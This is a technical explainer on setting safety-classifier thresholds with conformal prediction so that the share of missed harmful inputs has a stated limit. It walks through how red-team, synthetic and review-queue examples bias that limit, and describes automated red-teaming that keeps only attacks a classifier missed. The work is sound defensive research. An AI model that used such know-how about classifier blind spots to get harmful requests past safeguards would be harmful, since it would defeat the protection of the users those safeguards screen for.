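# Calibrating a safety classifier's miss rate on red-team and synthetic harmful examples

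## How a threshold is calibrated to limit missed harmful inputs

A safety classifier is a model that assigns a harm score to each input an AI system receives and flags the input if its score reaches a threshold. For example, a company running a chatbot might refuse a flagged message or send it to a human reviewer. The classifier learns to score inputs during training, but someone still has to choose the threshold, which determines what share of harmful inputs will get through.

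Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, can set the threshold so that the share of harmful inputs the classifier misses has a stated upper limit. The limit holds however accurate the classifier is, provided the harmful examples used to set the threshold are representative of the harmful inputs that arrive after release. Developers often have few real harmful inputs, so they use red-teaming, in which people or programs write inputs meant to make a system fail, or synthetic examples, which a language model writes on request.

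A chat service might screen for requests for help with fraud, such as phishing emails, fake invoices and scripts for romance scams. A classifier scores each request, with higher scores meaning more harmful, and the service flags requests that score at or above a threshold t. A request that breaks the service's written policy on fraud is a positive, regardless of its score. The miss rate (also called the false-negative rate) is the share of positives that score below t. The service aims for a miss rate of at most alpha, here 5%. It sets t using a calibration set of n labelled positives, each with its score, that were not used to train the classifier.

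The useful threshold is the highest one that keeps the miss rate at or below 5%. A threshold of zero would miss no harmful inputs, but it would flag every message on the service.

### The rule

The threshold t is the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k is alpha times (n + 1), rounded down. If k is 0, the calibration set is too small for the target miss rate, and the service has to flag every input.

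Suppose the service has 199 calibration positives. Then alpha × (n + 1) is 0.05 × 200, so k is 10 and t is the 10th smallest score. Nine calibration positives score below t and are missed. The 10th scores exactly t, so it is flagged. The chance of missing the next positive is at most 10/200, or 5%.

The n + 1 matters when the calibration set is small. With 100 positives, a service that tolerated 5% misses in its calibration set would allow five and put t at the 6th smallest score. Its chance of missing a new positive would then be 6/101, about 5.9%. The corrected rule allows four misses, which keeps the chance at 5/101, just under 5%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that when the target miss rate times n is a whole number, the uncorrected rule's catch rate falls below its target by that target divided by n + 1, which here is 0.95/101.

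### Why the limit holds

The proof's only assumption is that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives two common ways to satisfy it: independent draws from a single distribution, and random draws without replacement from a finite pool, such as last month's fraud requests. In the running case, the assumption covers 200 requests, the 199 in the calibration set and the next positive to arrive. Since every ordering of the 200 is equally likely, the new request is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks by score.

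Suppose first that no two scores are equal. The service misses the new positive exactly when its score is below the 10th smallest old score. At most nine old scores are then lower, so the new score is among the ten lowest of all 200. The chance of this is 10/200. For general n, the chance is k/(n + 1), which never exceeds alpha because k is alpha × (n + 1) rounded down.

Ties between scores can only lower the probability of a miss. We call a score low if at most k of the n + 1 scores, counting itself, are at or below it. A missed harmful input always has a low score, since fewer than k of the calibration scores are at or below it. At most k of the n + 1 scores can be low, because every low score is at or below the highest low score. By exchangeability, the new input's score is low with probability at most k/(n + 1), so the probability of a miss is also at most k/(n + 1).

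The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor. *Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2023) shows this with scores that are pure noise, where the guarantee still holds but the output is useless. A fraud screen with random scores would keep its 5% limit on misses by flagging about 95% of all inputs, including harmless ones such as recipes and homework. The rule therefore limits misses, while the false alarm rate depends on the classifier's quality. A service that cares more about false alarms can calibrate on harmless examples instead, as *ConformalGuard* (2026) does for language models that screen email for phishing. With a target of 1% false positives, and test emails from the same distribution as the calibration emails, the conformal threshold stayed within the target, while the non-conformal alternatives were off by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

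The argument depends on keeping the calibration positives out of training. A model tends to score the harmful examples it was trained on higher than new ones of the same kind, so calibrating on them would raise t and leave more new positives below it. *ReCIRC* (2026) states the usual condition that the model is treated as fixed and the data used to build it are assumed to be independent of the calibration and test points. A team that compares five classifiers on the same 199 positives and keeps the best violates this condition, because it has used the calibration positives to choose the model.

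The smallest limit above zero that n positives can support is 1/(n + 1), with t set at the lowest score in the set. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 positives, a 1% target 99, and a 0.1% target 999. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies classifiers that guard language models, evaluates them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from the Toxigen dataset and defines a "pessimistic" threshold as the minimum score among the known harmful instances. It correctly claims that this threshold gives zero misses on the observed data. For a new positive exchangeable with 100 such records, and a classifier that never trained on them, the limit would be 1/101, or just under 1%.

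### Only the positives enter

The rule uses only harmful messages, so the sample size n is the number of harmful messages. A million labelled messages that include 199 fraud requests give n = 199. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, treats the resulting guarantee as validity conditional on the label, and values it because it lets the user control the equivalents of the false-positive and false-negative rates separately.

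The miss rate also doesn't depend on the share of harmful requests in traffic. Suppose the service handles a million messages a month and 1,000 of them ask for help with fraud. At a miss rate of 5%, about 50 get through. If fraud requests double but are otherwise of the same kind, about 100 get through, and the miss rate is still 5%. Some published guarantees use a different denominator, so a claimed "1%" can't be interpreted without knowing what it is a percentage of. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate a phone's screen, limits the harmful actions an agent carries out as a share of all its actions. A 1% limit of that type would hold for the chat service with no screening at all, because only one message in a thousand is harmful.

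The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of harmful request. Suppose 95% of fraud requests ask for phishing emails, which the classifier always catches, and 5% ask for romance-scam scripts, which it always misses. The overall miss rate is 5%, so the service meets its target even though every romance-scam request gets through. If romance scams grew to 20% of fraud requests, the same threshold would miss 20% of all fraud requests. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses a similar two-group example to distinguish marginal coverage, which is an average over everybody, from conditional coverage, which has to hold within each group.

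A service that can tell the kinds apart when a request arrives can calibrate a separate threshold for each, and the proof then holds within each kind. This takes more data, because each kind needs at least 19 positives of its own for a 5% target miss rate.

### An average over calibration sets

The 5% describes the calibration procedure, not the particular threshold it produced. In the proof, both the 199 positives in the calibration set and the next positive are random. Once the service has its 199 scores, the threshold t and its true miss rate are fixed. That miss rate is unknown and may well be above 5%.

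If the scores are continuous and the positives are independent draws from one distribution, we can calculate how likely the true miss rate is to exceed the certified limit by a given amount. For each calibration score, the share of all positives that score below it is then a uniform draw between 0 and 1. The true miss rate at t is the k-th smallest of these n shares, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. The certified limit comes from the mean of this distribution, k/(n + 1).

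In the running case, the true miss rate follows a Beta(10, 190) distribution across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Nine in ten calibration sets would give a threshold with a true miss rate between roughly 2.8% and 7.8%, and about 46% of sets would give one with a rate above 5%. A service therefore can't assume that the particular threshold it has installed misses at most 5% of harmful inputs.

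More positives narrow the spread, though slowly, with the square root of their number:

| Positives (n) | t is the k-th smallest score, k = | Limit on the average miss rate | Standard deviation of the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 5% | 4.8 points |
| 99 | 5 | 5% | 2.2 points |
| 199 | 10 | 5% | 1.5 points |
| 999 | 50 | 5% | 0.7 points |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests that about 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes. With that many points and a target error rate of 10%, the true rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. The people running the service have to decide whether that range is narrow enough for fraud.

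A service that needs more than a limit on the average miss rate can choose a threshold t that keeps the miss rate within the target with high probability over calibration sets. Vovk gives the calculation in binomial form. If t is the k-th smallest score among n positives, the true miss rate exceeds alpha only if at most k − 1 of the positives fall in the lowest alpha share of the score distribution. The chance of that is a binomial probability. With 199 positives and a 5% target, it is 6.4% for k = 6 and 2.7% for k = 5. A service that wants 95% confidence therefore lowers t from the 10th smallest score to the 5th and accepts the extra false alarms.

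This stronger statement requires the draws to be independent, not just exchangeable, as Angelopoulos and colleagues stress in their textbook. Suppose a single how-to guide circulated among fraudsters one month and shaped all 200 requests. The requests could still be exchangeable, so the average guarantee would still hold. But the 199 scores would all be skewed in the same direction, so they would provide much less information about fraud requests in general than 199 independent scores would.

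### The rule as a case of conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) generalizes the threshold rule from yes-or-no misses to any numerical loss that has an upper bound B and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The method picks the least cautious setting at which the sum of the n calibration losses, plus B, is at most alpha × (n + 1). The expected loss on the next example is then at most alpha. Adding B is equivalent to assuming the worst possible loss on that example.

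Lowering the threshold t makes a safety classifier more cautious. The loss is 1 for a missed harmful example and 0 for a flagged one, so the maximum loss B is 1 and the condition becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ alpha. With 199 harmful examples and alpha = 0.05, this allows at most nine misses, so t is set to the 10th smallest score.

The general version is useful when errors come in degrees. If the service scored whole conversations, each with several fraudulent requests, the loss could be the fraction of those requests that went unflagged. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a similar loss on medical images, measuring the fraction of a gut polyp's pixels that a model failed to mark. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a 10% target and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, consistent with the theorem, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Individual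 runs fell both above and below the 10% target.

The original method requires a loss that never rises as the classifier becomes more cautious. A plain miss rate meets this requirement, but a loss that combines misses and false alarms does not, because lowering t reduces misses and increases false alarms. For such losses, the original method can fail by an arbitrary amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) recovers a guarantee for procedures whose chosen setting is stable, meaning that adding or removing one example changes the risk only slightly.

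The 5% limit on missed requests requires the next positive to be exchangeable with the 199 used to set the threshold. Randomly selecting messages from the service's own traffic and labelling them carefully would come close to ensuring this. But if one message in a thousand is a fraud request, finding 199 of them this way means labelling about 199,000 messages. A service without the staff for this will probably take its positives from a red-team exercise, a text generator or a file of past incidents. It can still set the threshold at the 10th smallest score and calculate a 5% limit, but that limit may not apply to the harmful requests its own users send.

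## Naming the harmful inputs that count and tracing how the examples were chosen

Before gathering any examples, the chat service has to write down which harmful requests its 5% limit covers. These requests are the target population, meaning the positives from a stated service and period to which the certified miss rate (the limit the theorem gives) applies. The service then has to trace how each group of calibration examples was chosen, because a selection step that favours high or low scores will move the threshold.

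### The target population

For the fraud screen, the definition might cover every user request from July to September that two trained reviewers judge to break version 3 of the fraud policy, including requests from people trying to evade the screen. Changing any part of this definition can change the miss rate, even if the classifier and threshold stay the same.

When people send more than one request, the miss rate can depend on whether we count requests, users or attacks. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests, five from each of 200 users, and the classifier misses 100 of them. The miss rate by request is 10%. If all the misses come from 20 users, then 10% of users got something through, but if each miss comes from a different user, 50% did. Counting by attack can change the rate even more. If a fraudster rewords a refused request nine times and succeeds on the tenth try, the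 miss rate for that attempt is 10% by request and 100% by attack.

Some harm is visible only across a conversation. Ant Group's SingGuard team builds guardrails, which are safety classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. According to *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), the team's benchmark covers only risks that a single message reveals, so a miss rate measured on it doesn't cover a fraud that someone builds up over several innocent-looking turns. To limit the miss rate per conversation, a service needs a calibration set of conversations, each with one score.

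The period matters because new kinds of harm keep appearing. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the Chinese company Sangfor runs on its customers' live traffic. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats required changes to it. A limit for last month can be based on random draws from that month's requests, but a limit for next quarter also requires assuming that the mix of requests will stay the same.

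The labelling policy determines which requests count as positives. Suppose the classifier misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and 60 of those misses are among 100 borderline requests, such as pushy sales letters. If the service revises its policy to allow the borderline requests, 900 positives and 40 misses remain, and the miss rate falls from 10% to 4.4%.

Published policies differ more than their category names suggest. *SingGuard-NSFA* treats a request for 50,000 words on the history of quantum mechanics as harmful, because it wastes computing resources, but a request for 5,000 words as harmless. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) labels texts for Singapore, and its instructions put abuse about a person's sexuality under insults because sexuality isn't on its list of traits protected there. A miss rate for "hate" based on those labels therefore excludes this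 abuse.

The definition of harmful inputs must also explicitly include or exclude requests from deliberate attackers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful requests come from ordinary users, and the classifier misses 27 of them, while the other 100 come from practised attackers, and it misses 73. The miss rate is 3% without the attackers and 10% with them. Attackers change their methods when the classifier stops them, so a limit on the miss rate that includes them can go out of date quickly.

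### How an example gets into the file

A source is the process that produced a group of calibration examples, such as one red-team exercise or one text generator. Each source has a selection step that determines which examples the team ends up with. In the table below, the effect of that step is "documented" if a published procedure, a measurement or the selection rule itself establishes it, and "inferred" if it is only a reasonable expectation.

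| Source | What gets a positive into the file | Effect on scores | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | Someone collected and labelled it for another purpose | Could go either way | Mismatch documented, direction unknown |
| Text generated from a policy | A prompt asked for it and other models agreed with the label | Higher, if the prompt favours clear cases | Inferred, with some evidence against |
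| Human red-teaming | A tester thought it might beat the system | Lower | Inferred |
| Automated red-teaming against the classifier | The classifier missed it | Lower on the classifier attacked | Documented |
| Review queue | The classifier flagged it and a reviewer confirmed it | Higher, with none below the threshold then in use | Documented |
| Incident file | Somebody noticed a failure and reported it | Often lower, but not always | Documented as mixed |

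A review queue excludes all harmful examples that scored below the threshold in use, and a file of successful attacks on the classifier excludes all those that scored above it. Most calibration sets mix several sources, but the sources' biases will cancel only by luck.

### Public datasets

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that public data was a poor match for production traffic when OpenAI built its moderation classifier. Public datasets mostly held short texts from places such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while messages in OpenAI's production traffic were usually much longer and often contained worked examples to guide the language model.

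The team trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them all on production messages. It measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is at most 1 and is higher when a classifier finds more of the rare harmful messages with fewer false alarms. For self-harm, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.06. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled production messages raised it to 0.62. For hateful content, the corresponding scores were 0.42, 0.55 and 0.84.

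These results show a large mismatch between public data and production traffic, but not whether public positives score higher or lower than production ones. The direction of that difference determines whether a threshold set on public positives would be too high or too low.

Each public dataset is also labelled under its own policy. Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective API, Jigsaw's comment-scoring service. OpenAI's classifier did better on texts labelled under OpenAI's policy, and Perspective did better on most of the categories in Jigsaw's own dataset. A service that uses harmful examples from a public dataset should relabel them under its own policy before using their classifier scores.

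OpenAI responded to the mismatch by generating synthetic text, red-teaming its models and using the classifier to help choose production messages for labelling. These methods improved the training data. But each has its own selection step, which matters when a team calibrates on the resulting positives.

### Generated text

When a language model writes the examples, they are selected through its prompt. *SingGuard-NSFA* includes the full prompt, which the SingGuard team sent to 74 language models to generate pairs of messages, one harmful and one harmless but similar on the surface. The prompt includes instructions to keep a clear boundary between the two and skip doubtful examples. Another model then labels every message, and the pipeline discards those whose label differs from the generator's. For the benchmark, seven models label each message, and at least four must agree.

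Inputs from real users include doubtful cases that the generated examples leave out. The generated positives are therefore probably clearer than real ones and score higher, which would put the threshold too high.

The SingGuard team tested ten competing guardrails on 29,474 generated harmful examples and 2,315 harmful examples adapted from five public datasets. Nine of the ten missed a larger share of the generated examples. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 47.5% of the generated examples and 13.0% of the adapted ones. SingGuard's own models, which the team had trained on text from a similar pipeline, missed between 1% and 4% of each set.

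The labelling policy probably explains part of this. Most of the competing guardrails detect content such as violence or hate, or attempts to hijack a model, so they wouldn't be expected to flag a request for a very long essay. Neither set came from deployment traffic, so the comparison can't show whether generated positives score higher or lower than real ones. It does show that the same generated text can be easy for one classifier and hard for another, so a team has to test its own classifier to find out which way the scores differ.

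Details of the prompt can also lower scores. Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write texts about self-harm from a template that told it not to use the phrase "self-harm". Without this obvious cue, the texts may score lower than texts from users who mention self-harm openly.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes a JPMorgan Chase method meant to make generated text realistic. One model writes harmful queries, and a second model, the discriminator, compares each one with a real query and tries to identify which was generated. The discriminator's reasons then guide revisions to the first model's prompt. But all the real queries are harmless, and all the generated ones are harmful. When the team also let the discriminator's instructions evolve, it began judging harm instead of realism, and the team had to freeze the instructions.

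The process therefore favors attacks that read like harmless queries, and the comparison includes no real attacks. This might lower the scores of the generated positives, but the team didn't measure whether it does.

### Red-team examples

Human testers pick ideas that seem likely to work, look at the response and try again, so their examples aren't a random sample of harmful requests. If they are attacking the classifier, their examples should score lower than ordinary harmful requests. If they are attacking the chatbot behind it, they may write blunt requests that the classifier catches easily.

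Some red-team exercises find few harmful examples that the classifier misses. Markov and colleagues report two weaknesses that OpenAI's internal red-teaming found, and both were false alarms. The classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" symbol, apparently because many hateful examples in its training data were tweets. It also scored harmless sentences about cats too high when they contained words such as "black".

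Automated red-teaming can select explicitly for a classifier's mistakes. Chua and colleagues built RabakBench, a benchmark of 1,341 texts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. For part of it, one language model wrote test messages for five existing classifiers. A second model received each verdict and the history of attempts, and was instructed to steer the first towards false positives and false negatives. The successful attacks went into the benchmark after a human reviewer removed those that made no sense or didn't fit local usage. A harmful message could therefore enter by this route only if the classifier under attack had missed it.

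It is harder to tell how much selecting attacks this way lowers other classifiers' scores, because RabakBench also contains ordinary forum comments and rewritten versions of them. WildGuard, which was not one of the five classifiers attacked, has an average F1 score (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) of 86.1% on standard English benchmarks and 47.3% on RabakBench. Most of that drop comes from the Malay and Tamil translations. WildGuard scores 78.9% on the Singlish originals, so the selection of attacks could explain at most a modest part of the drop.

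### Why successful attacks are not enough

A team that keeps only its successful attacks cannot calculate the miss rate, because it has no record of how many attacks it tried. Suppose the chat service's testers start from 200 fraud ideas and reword each one until a version gets past the classifier. If every version has a 5% chance of getting past, they will write about 4,000 requests to get 200 misses. The miss rate is about 5% in the full log but 100% in a file of only the successes.

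Every score in the successes-only file is below the current threshold. The calibration rule sets the new threshold to one of those scores, so the threshold must fall, however well the classifier does on the attempts left out of the file. The lower threshold would cause more false alarms for the service.

The file also distorts the mix of ideas. If testers give up on an idea after ten tries, about 120 of the 200 ideas never produce a success and so never enter the file. In this example every idea is equally hard for the classifier, but in practice the missing ideas will mostly be the ones it handles well.

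A team can misread even a full log if it ignores the stopping rule. In the example where testers continue until they succeed, an analyst might calculate the share of misses for each idea and then average over the ideas. The result would be about 15.8%, three times the true chance per attempt, because an idea that succeeds on the first attempt counts as a 100% miss rate. Dividing all the misses by all the attempts avoids this error, but the result is still the miss rate for the testers' attempts, which may be far from the rate for users' requests.

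### Real positives found through the classifier

Real messages can be just as biased as purpose-written ones if the classifier helped to find them. OpenAI, for example, used a form of active learning to choose messages for labelling. Markov and colleagues scored a large random sample of production traffic with their latest model. Reviewers then labelled a mixture of messages drawn at random, messages with high scores, and messages with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain.

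This saved a lot of labelling. About 40% of the messages chosen this way were harmful in some category, compared with 3.4% of random ones. Hateful threats were 22 times as common. But reviewers could see a harmful message with a very low score only if it came from the random part of the mixture, so the labelled positives under-represent the classifier's worst misses.

A review queue is a more extreme case because it contains only messages that the classifier flagged. Suppose a chat service receives 1,000 harmful requests. The classifier flags 900, which reviewers confirm as harmful, and misses 100. Complaints later reveal 10 of those misses. The service now has 910 confirmed positives, including 10 misses, which gives a miss rate of 1.1% even though the true rate is 10%.

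The size of the error depends on how many missed requests surface:

| Share of the 100 missed requests that surface | Positives in the file | Miss rate in the file | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 950 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 10% | 910 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 901 | 0.1% | 10% |

In general, the odds of a miss in the file are the true odds multiplied by the chance that a missed request surfaces and divided by the chance that reviewers confirm a flagged one. Here the true odds are 100 to 900. Missed requests surface 10% of the time and reviewers confirm every harmful request the classifier flags, so the odds in the file are 10 to 900. A service that gets few complaints will therefore seem to have an excellent classifier, even if people don't complain because victims of fraud don't know which chatbot wrote the email.

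Calibrating on the file raises the true miss rate from 10% to 13.4%, although the calculated limit is just under 5%. With 910 positives and a 5% target, the rule sets the threshold at the 45th smallest score. Only ten scores in the file are below the old threshold, so the new one is higher. It misses the 100 requests that the old threshold missed, plus 34 that the old one caught.

If the service calibrates only on the review queue, the rule can never lower the threshold, because the queue contains no lower scores. Each recalibration raises the threshold further. Suppose another 1,000 harmful requests with the same scores arrive every month, and the service recalibrates on whatever its current threshold flagged. Its true miss rate rises from 10% to 14.4%, then to 18.5% and 22.4%, while the calculated limit on that rate stays at 5%.

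Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors often order a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, for patients who test positive on a screening test, but not for most of those who test negative. A study that includes only the examined patients then overstates how much disease the test catches. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction that applies the rate of disease among examined patients with a given test result to all patients with that result.

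The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result and recorded characteristics, the choice of whom to examine is unrelated to who is ill. Complaints violate this assumption badly. If the chat service looked into 20 complaints about unflagged messages and found 10 harmful requests, the correction would estimate that half of all unflagged messages were harmful. The assumption holds for a random audit, in which people review messages drawn from all traffic, flagged or not, with known probabilities.

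### Incident files

An incident file starts from failures, so its harmful examples may score low. Sangfor's staff gather new attack techniques from customers' reports, internal red-team exercises, research papers and security forums. They learn of new kinds of harmful content mainly from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests the guardrail let through. The system also looks for clusters of at least 30 messages unlike anything in the training data, which staff then review.

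The resulting positives don't all score low. Ming and colleagues tested the guardrail version in use at the end of March 2026 on two of the new threats. It caught only 42.6% of harmful gambling requests, but 97.4% of harmful requests that used role-play. Its main fault on role-play was blocking harmless messages, which it did 66.9% of the time. Positives from the gambling incident would lower the threshold, while those from the role-play incident would do little to lower it.

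The direction also depends on the version of the classifier. After Sangfor retrained the guardrail with generated gambling examples, it caught 98.9% of the harmful requests in the same gambling test set. Scores recorded before a retraining can't be used to calibrate the new version, so the service has to score the examples again.

Sangfor's training data passes through another filter that would distort a calibration set. The filter keeps every generated example that the current guardrail misclassifies or is uncertain about, but only some of the rest. For gambling, these hard examples made up 52% of the 4,000 generated and 76% of the 2,740 kept. Ming and colleagues found that this selection made training more efficient. If a team set aside part of the filtered data for calibration, the measured miss rate would depend on the filter as well as the classifier.

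### What developers report and what they should record

Some developers now train on synthetic text and test on real messages. Lakara and colleagues kept all synthetic text out of their test sets so that the results wouldn't depend on its quirks. They concede that generated queries may not capture the variety of real ones. Ming and colleagues likewise built their main test sets for new threats from production traffic.

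Using real messages removes one source of bias, but the way a team finds them can introduce another. Lakara and colleagues tested JPMorgan Chase's prompt-injection guardrail, which looks for attempts to override a model's instructions, on 581 queries, of which 114 (about 20%) were unsafe. That share seems high for an internal search tool for financial reports, so somebody probably went looking for unsafe queries, but the team doesn't explain how. If an earlier filter helped to find them, verification bias could make the new guardrail look better than it is.

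A team can avoid doubt about how it chose its examples by keeping records as it collects them, since most of the details can't be reconstructed later. For red-teaming, it should log every attempt, including failures, with the classifier's score and version. It should also label each attempt with the seed idea it came from, because fifty rewordings of one idea provide much less information than fifty separate ideas. Finally, it should record the stopping rule, such as ten tries per idea or two hours per tester.

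For generated text, the equivalent record includes the model, the exact prompt, each filter and the number of examples it removed. For real messages, it includes how each one reached a reviewer and, if selection was at least partly random, the probability of selection. An incident that arrived through a complaint has no known selection probability, and this should be recorded.

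## When red-team or synthetic examples can stand in for real ones

Good records of where calibration examples came from don't show whether a threshold set on them will hold for a service's users. The 5% limit on the miss rate carries over to users' harmful requests if the examples are exchangeable with them, but red-team and synthetic examples almost never are. It is also enough that the classifier gives the examples and the real harmful requests the same distribution of scores. An even weaker condition is enough too, that the real harmful requests fall below the threshold no more often than the examples do.

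### Exchangeable inputs

The inputs aren't exchangeable if a reader could pick the user's request out from the calibration examples more often than chance. Testers tend to write complete, correctly spelled requests, while a user might paste in half an email thread and ask for a reply that gets the money sent today.

If red-team or synthetic examples are exchangeable with real ones, the limit on the miss rate also holds for real ones. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (2022) shows that exchangeable inputs scored in the same way have exchangeable scores.

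Even real requests can fail this test when the mix of requests changes over time. For example, a random sample of June's fraud requests isn't exchangeable with December's if users started asking for fake parcel-delivery notices in between.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that decides which lung cancer patients can skip human review. The model came from one group of patients and the researchers wanted to use it on another, so they repeatedly split the second group at random, set thresholds on one part and counted misses on a separate part. They claim exchangeability only between those parts, not between the two groups of patients. This left them with so few positives that, when they calibrated the positives separately, they could not set a useful threshold and the system sent nearly everyone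 to review.

False-alarm rates have the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safety training. It warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may produce a very different false-alarm rate on real users' messages.

### Equal scores

The rule uses only scores, so calibration examples can read differently from real requests. The threshold is valid if the calibration scores and the score of the next real harmful request are independent draws from the same distribution. For example, generated phishing emails might have perfect grammar while users' drafts are full of mistakes. If the classifier responds to the request for a bank password and not to the grammar, the two groups can still have the same score distribution.

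A theorem in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) shows that the possible loss of coverage depends on a distance between distributions of scores. If that distance is zero, no coverage is lost, however different the texts are.

But scores can match by coincidence. Suppose 10% of users' fraud requests are for romance-scam scripts, which the classifier scores low. The calibration set has no romance scams, but 10% of it consists of fake investment pitches that happen to score just as low. The calculated 5% limit on the miss rate holds until the developers retrain the classifier on more investment fraud. The pitches now score high, so recalibration raises the threshold above the romance scams' scores. The service then misses at least 10% of real fraud requests, though the calculated limit is still 5%.

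Equal scores from one version of a classifier therefore don't guarantee equal scores from another version or another classifier. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) prove in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that, for any pattern of labelling errors in the calibration data, some scoring function makes coverage worse. The same reasoning applies to red-team and synthetic examples. If any kind of fraud is more common among users than in the calibration set, a classifier that gives that kind its lowest scores will have a higher miss rate than the calibration set suggests.

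### The one-sided condition

The limit on the miss rate holds if, at every threshold the rule could produce, real positives score below that threshold no more often than calibration positives do. The two groups don't need to have the same score distribution.

Let G(t) be the chance that a new example from the calibration source scores below t, and F(t) the chance that a real harmful request does. The threshold t varies with the calibration set. Averaged over calibration sets, G(t) is at most alpha, which is the ordinary guarantee for a new example from the same source. If F(t) is no larger than G(t) at every possible threshold, the average of F(t) is also at most alpha. This step assumes that the real harmful request doesn't depend on the calibration set or the threshold.

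Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023) prove a more general version in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*. Applied to miss rates, their theorem limits the true rate to alpha plus the average of F(t) − G(t). The theorem is about mislabelled calibration data, but the argument doesn't depend on why the scores differ. They also derive a one-sided condition under which the guarantee still holds, but acknowledge that it is unclear how to check that condition in practice.

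In practice, only a small part of the score range matters. With 199 calibration positives and a 5% target, the threshold falls between the 2nd and 10th percentiles of the calibration source about 99% of the time. How the stand-in and real examples compare above that range has almost no effect on the limit on the miss rate.

However, the real miss rate may be well below the limit. Suppose calibration scores are normal with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, while real positives have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A threshold that misses 5% of the calibration examples is about −0.14, and only 1.6% of real positives fall below it. If harmless requests have mean −1 and the same standard deviation, the service flags 19.6% of them, compared with 8.8% if the threshold were set on real positives.

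Labelling errors can have the same effect. If 10 of the 199 calibration positives are harmless requests that a reviewer mistakenly marked as fraud, and all ten score below every true positive, the 10th smallest score belongs to a harmless request. The service misses almost no fraud, but its threshold falls among the scores of ordinary messages.

Sesia and colleagues get their one-sided result by assuming that labelling errors are unrelated to an input's content once its true label is known. Reviewers who overlook subtle fraud violate this assumption, because the positives they miss probably have low scores. The pattern of errors also mattered in simulations by Einbinder and colleagues. With purely random errors and an ideal classifier, coverage rose from its 90% target to about 94%, but coverage fell when errors relabelled the rarest classes as the most common one.

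### Are red-team examples harder than real ones?

A threshold low enough to catch red-team examples is more than low enough for other users' harmful examples if the red-team examples score lower on this particular classifier, if they do so throughout the low tail, and if they include every ordinary kind of harm. This argument relies on the one-sided condition. Testers are trying to beat the system and most users aren't, but that difference alone doesn't show that the condition holds.

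The evidence that curated examples score lower is mixed. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), four detectors averaged 31% accuracy on simulated harmful comments, against 63% or more on six existing benchmarks. The simulated comments were therefore harder than other curated examples, but they may not be harder than live traffic. Other results suggest the opposite. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that guard models did far worse on newly written harmful prompts than on published ones, with a gap of 57 percentage points for one model. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), standard safety datasets over-represent openly incriminating wording that real bad actors rarely use.

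An example that evaded last year's classifier may be easy for this year's to catch, particularly if the developers trained on it. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes more generally that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a mismatch will lead to too much coverage or too little.

Red-team examples can score lower than real positives on average and still have fewer very low scores. Suppose red-team scores are normal with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, while those of real positives are normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. At a threshold of 1.5, the classifier would miss half the red-team examples but only 31% of real positives, so the red-team miss rate would be a conservative estimate. But a threshold set to miss 5% of red-team examples would be 0.68, and the classifier would then miss 9.3% of real positives.

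About 16% of the positives in each distribution score below 1. At any lower threshold, the classifier misses a larger share of real positives than of red-team ones, and a demanding miss-rate target always puts the threshold below 1.

This could easily happen in practice. Testers who work from one list of known tricks will write examples with similar scores. Users are more varied. Many openly ask for help with fraud, and a few write requests unlike anything the testers tried. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives label noise in cases where the noise spreads out the calibration scores. Here the red-team scores are only half as spread out as the real ones, so those results don't show that the guarantee holds.

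The argument can fail if the red team leaves out a kind of harm, even if every red-team example is harder than its real counterpart. Suppose 8% of users' fraud requests are for fake invoices in Portuguese, which no tester thought to try, and the classifier misses 60% of them. The red team's other examples have pushed the threshold low enough that the classifier misses only 2% of the remaining requests. The overall miss rate is still 6.6%.

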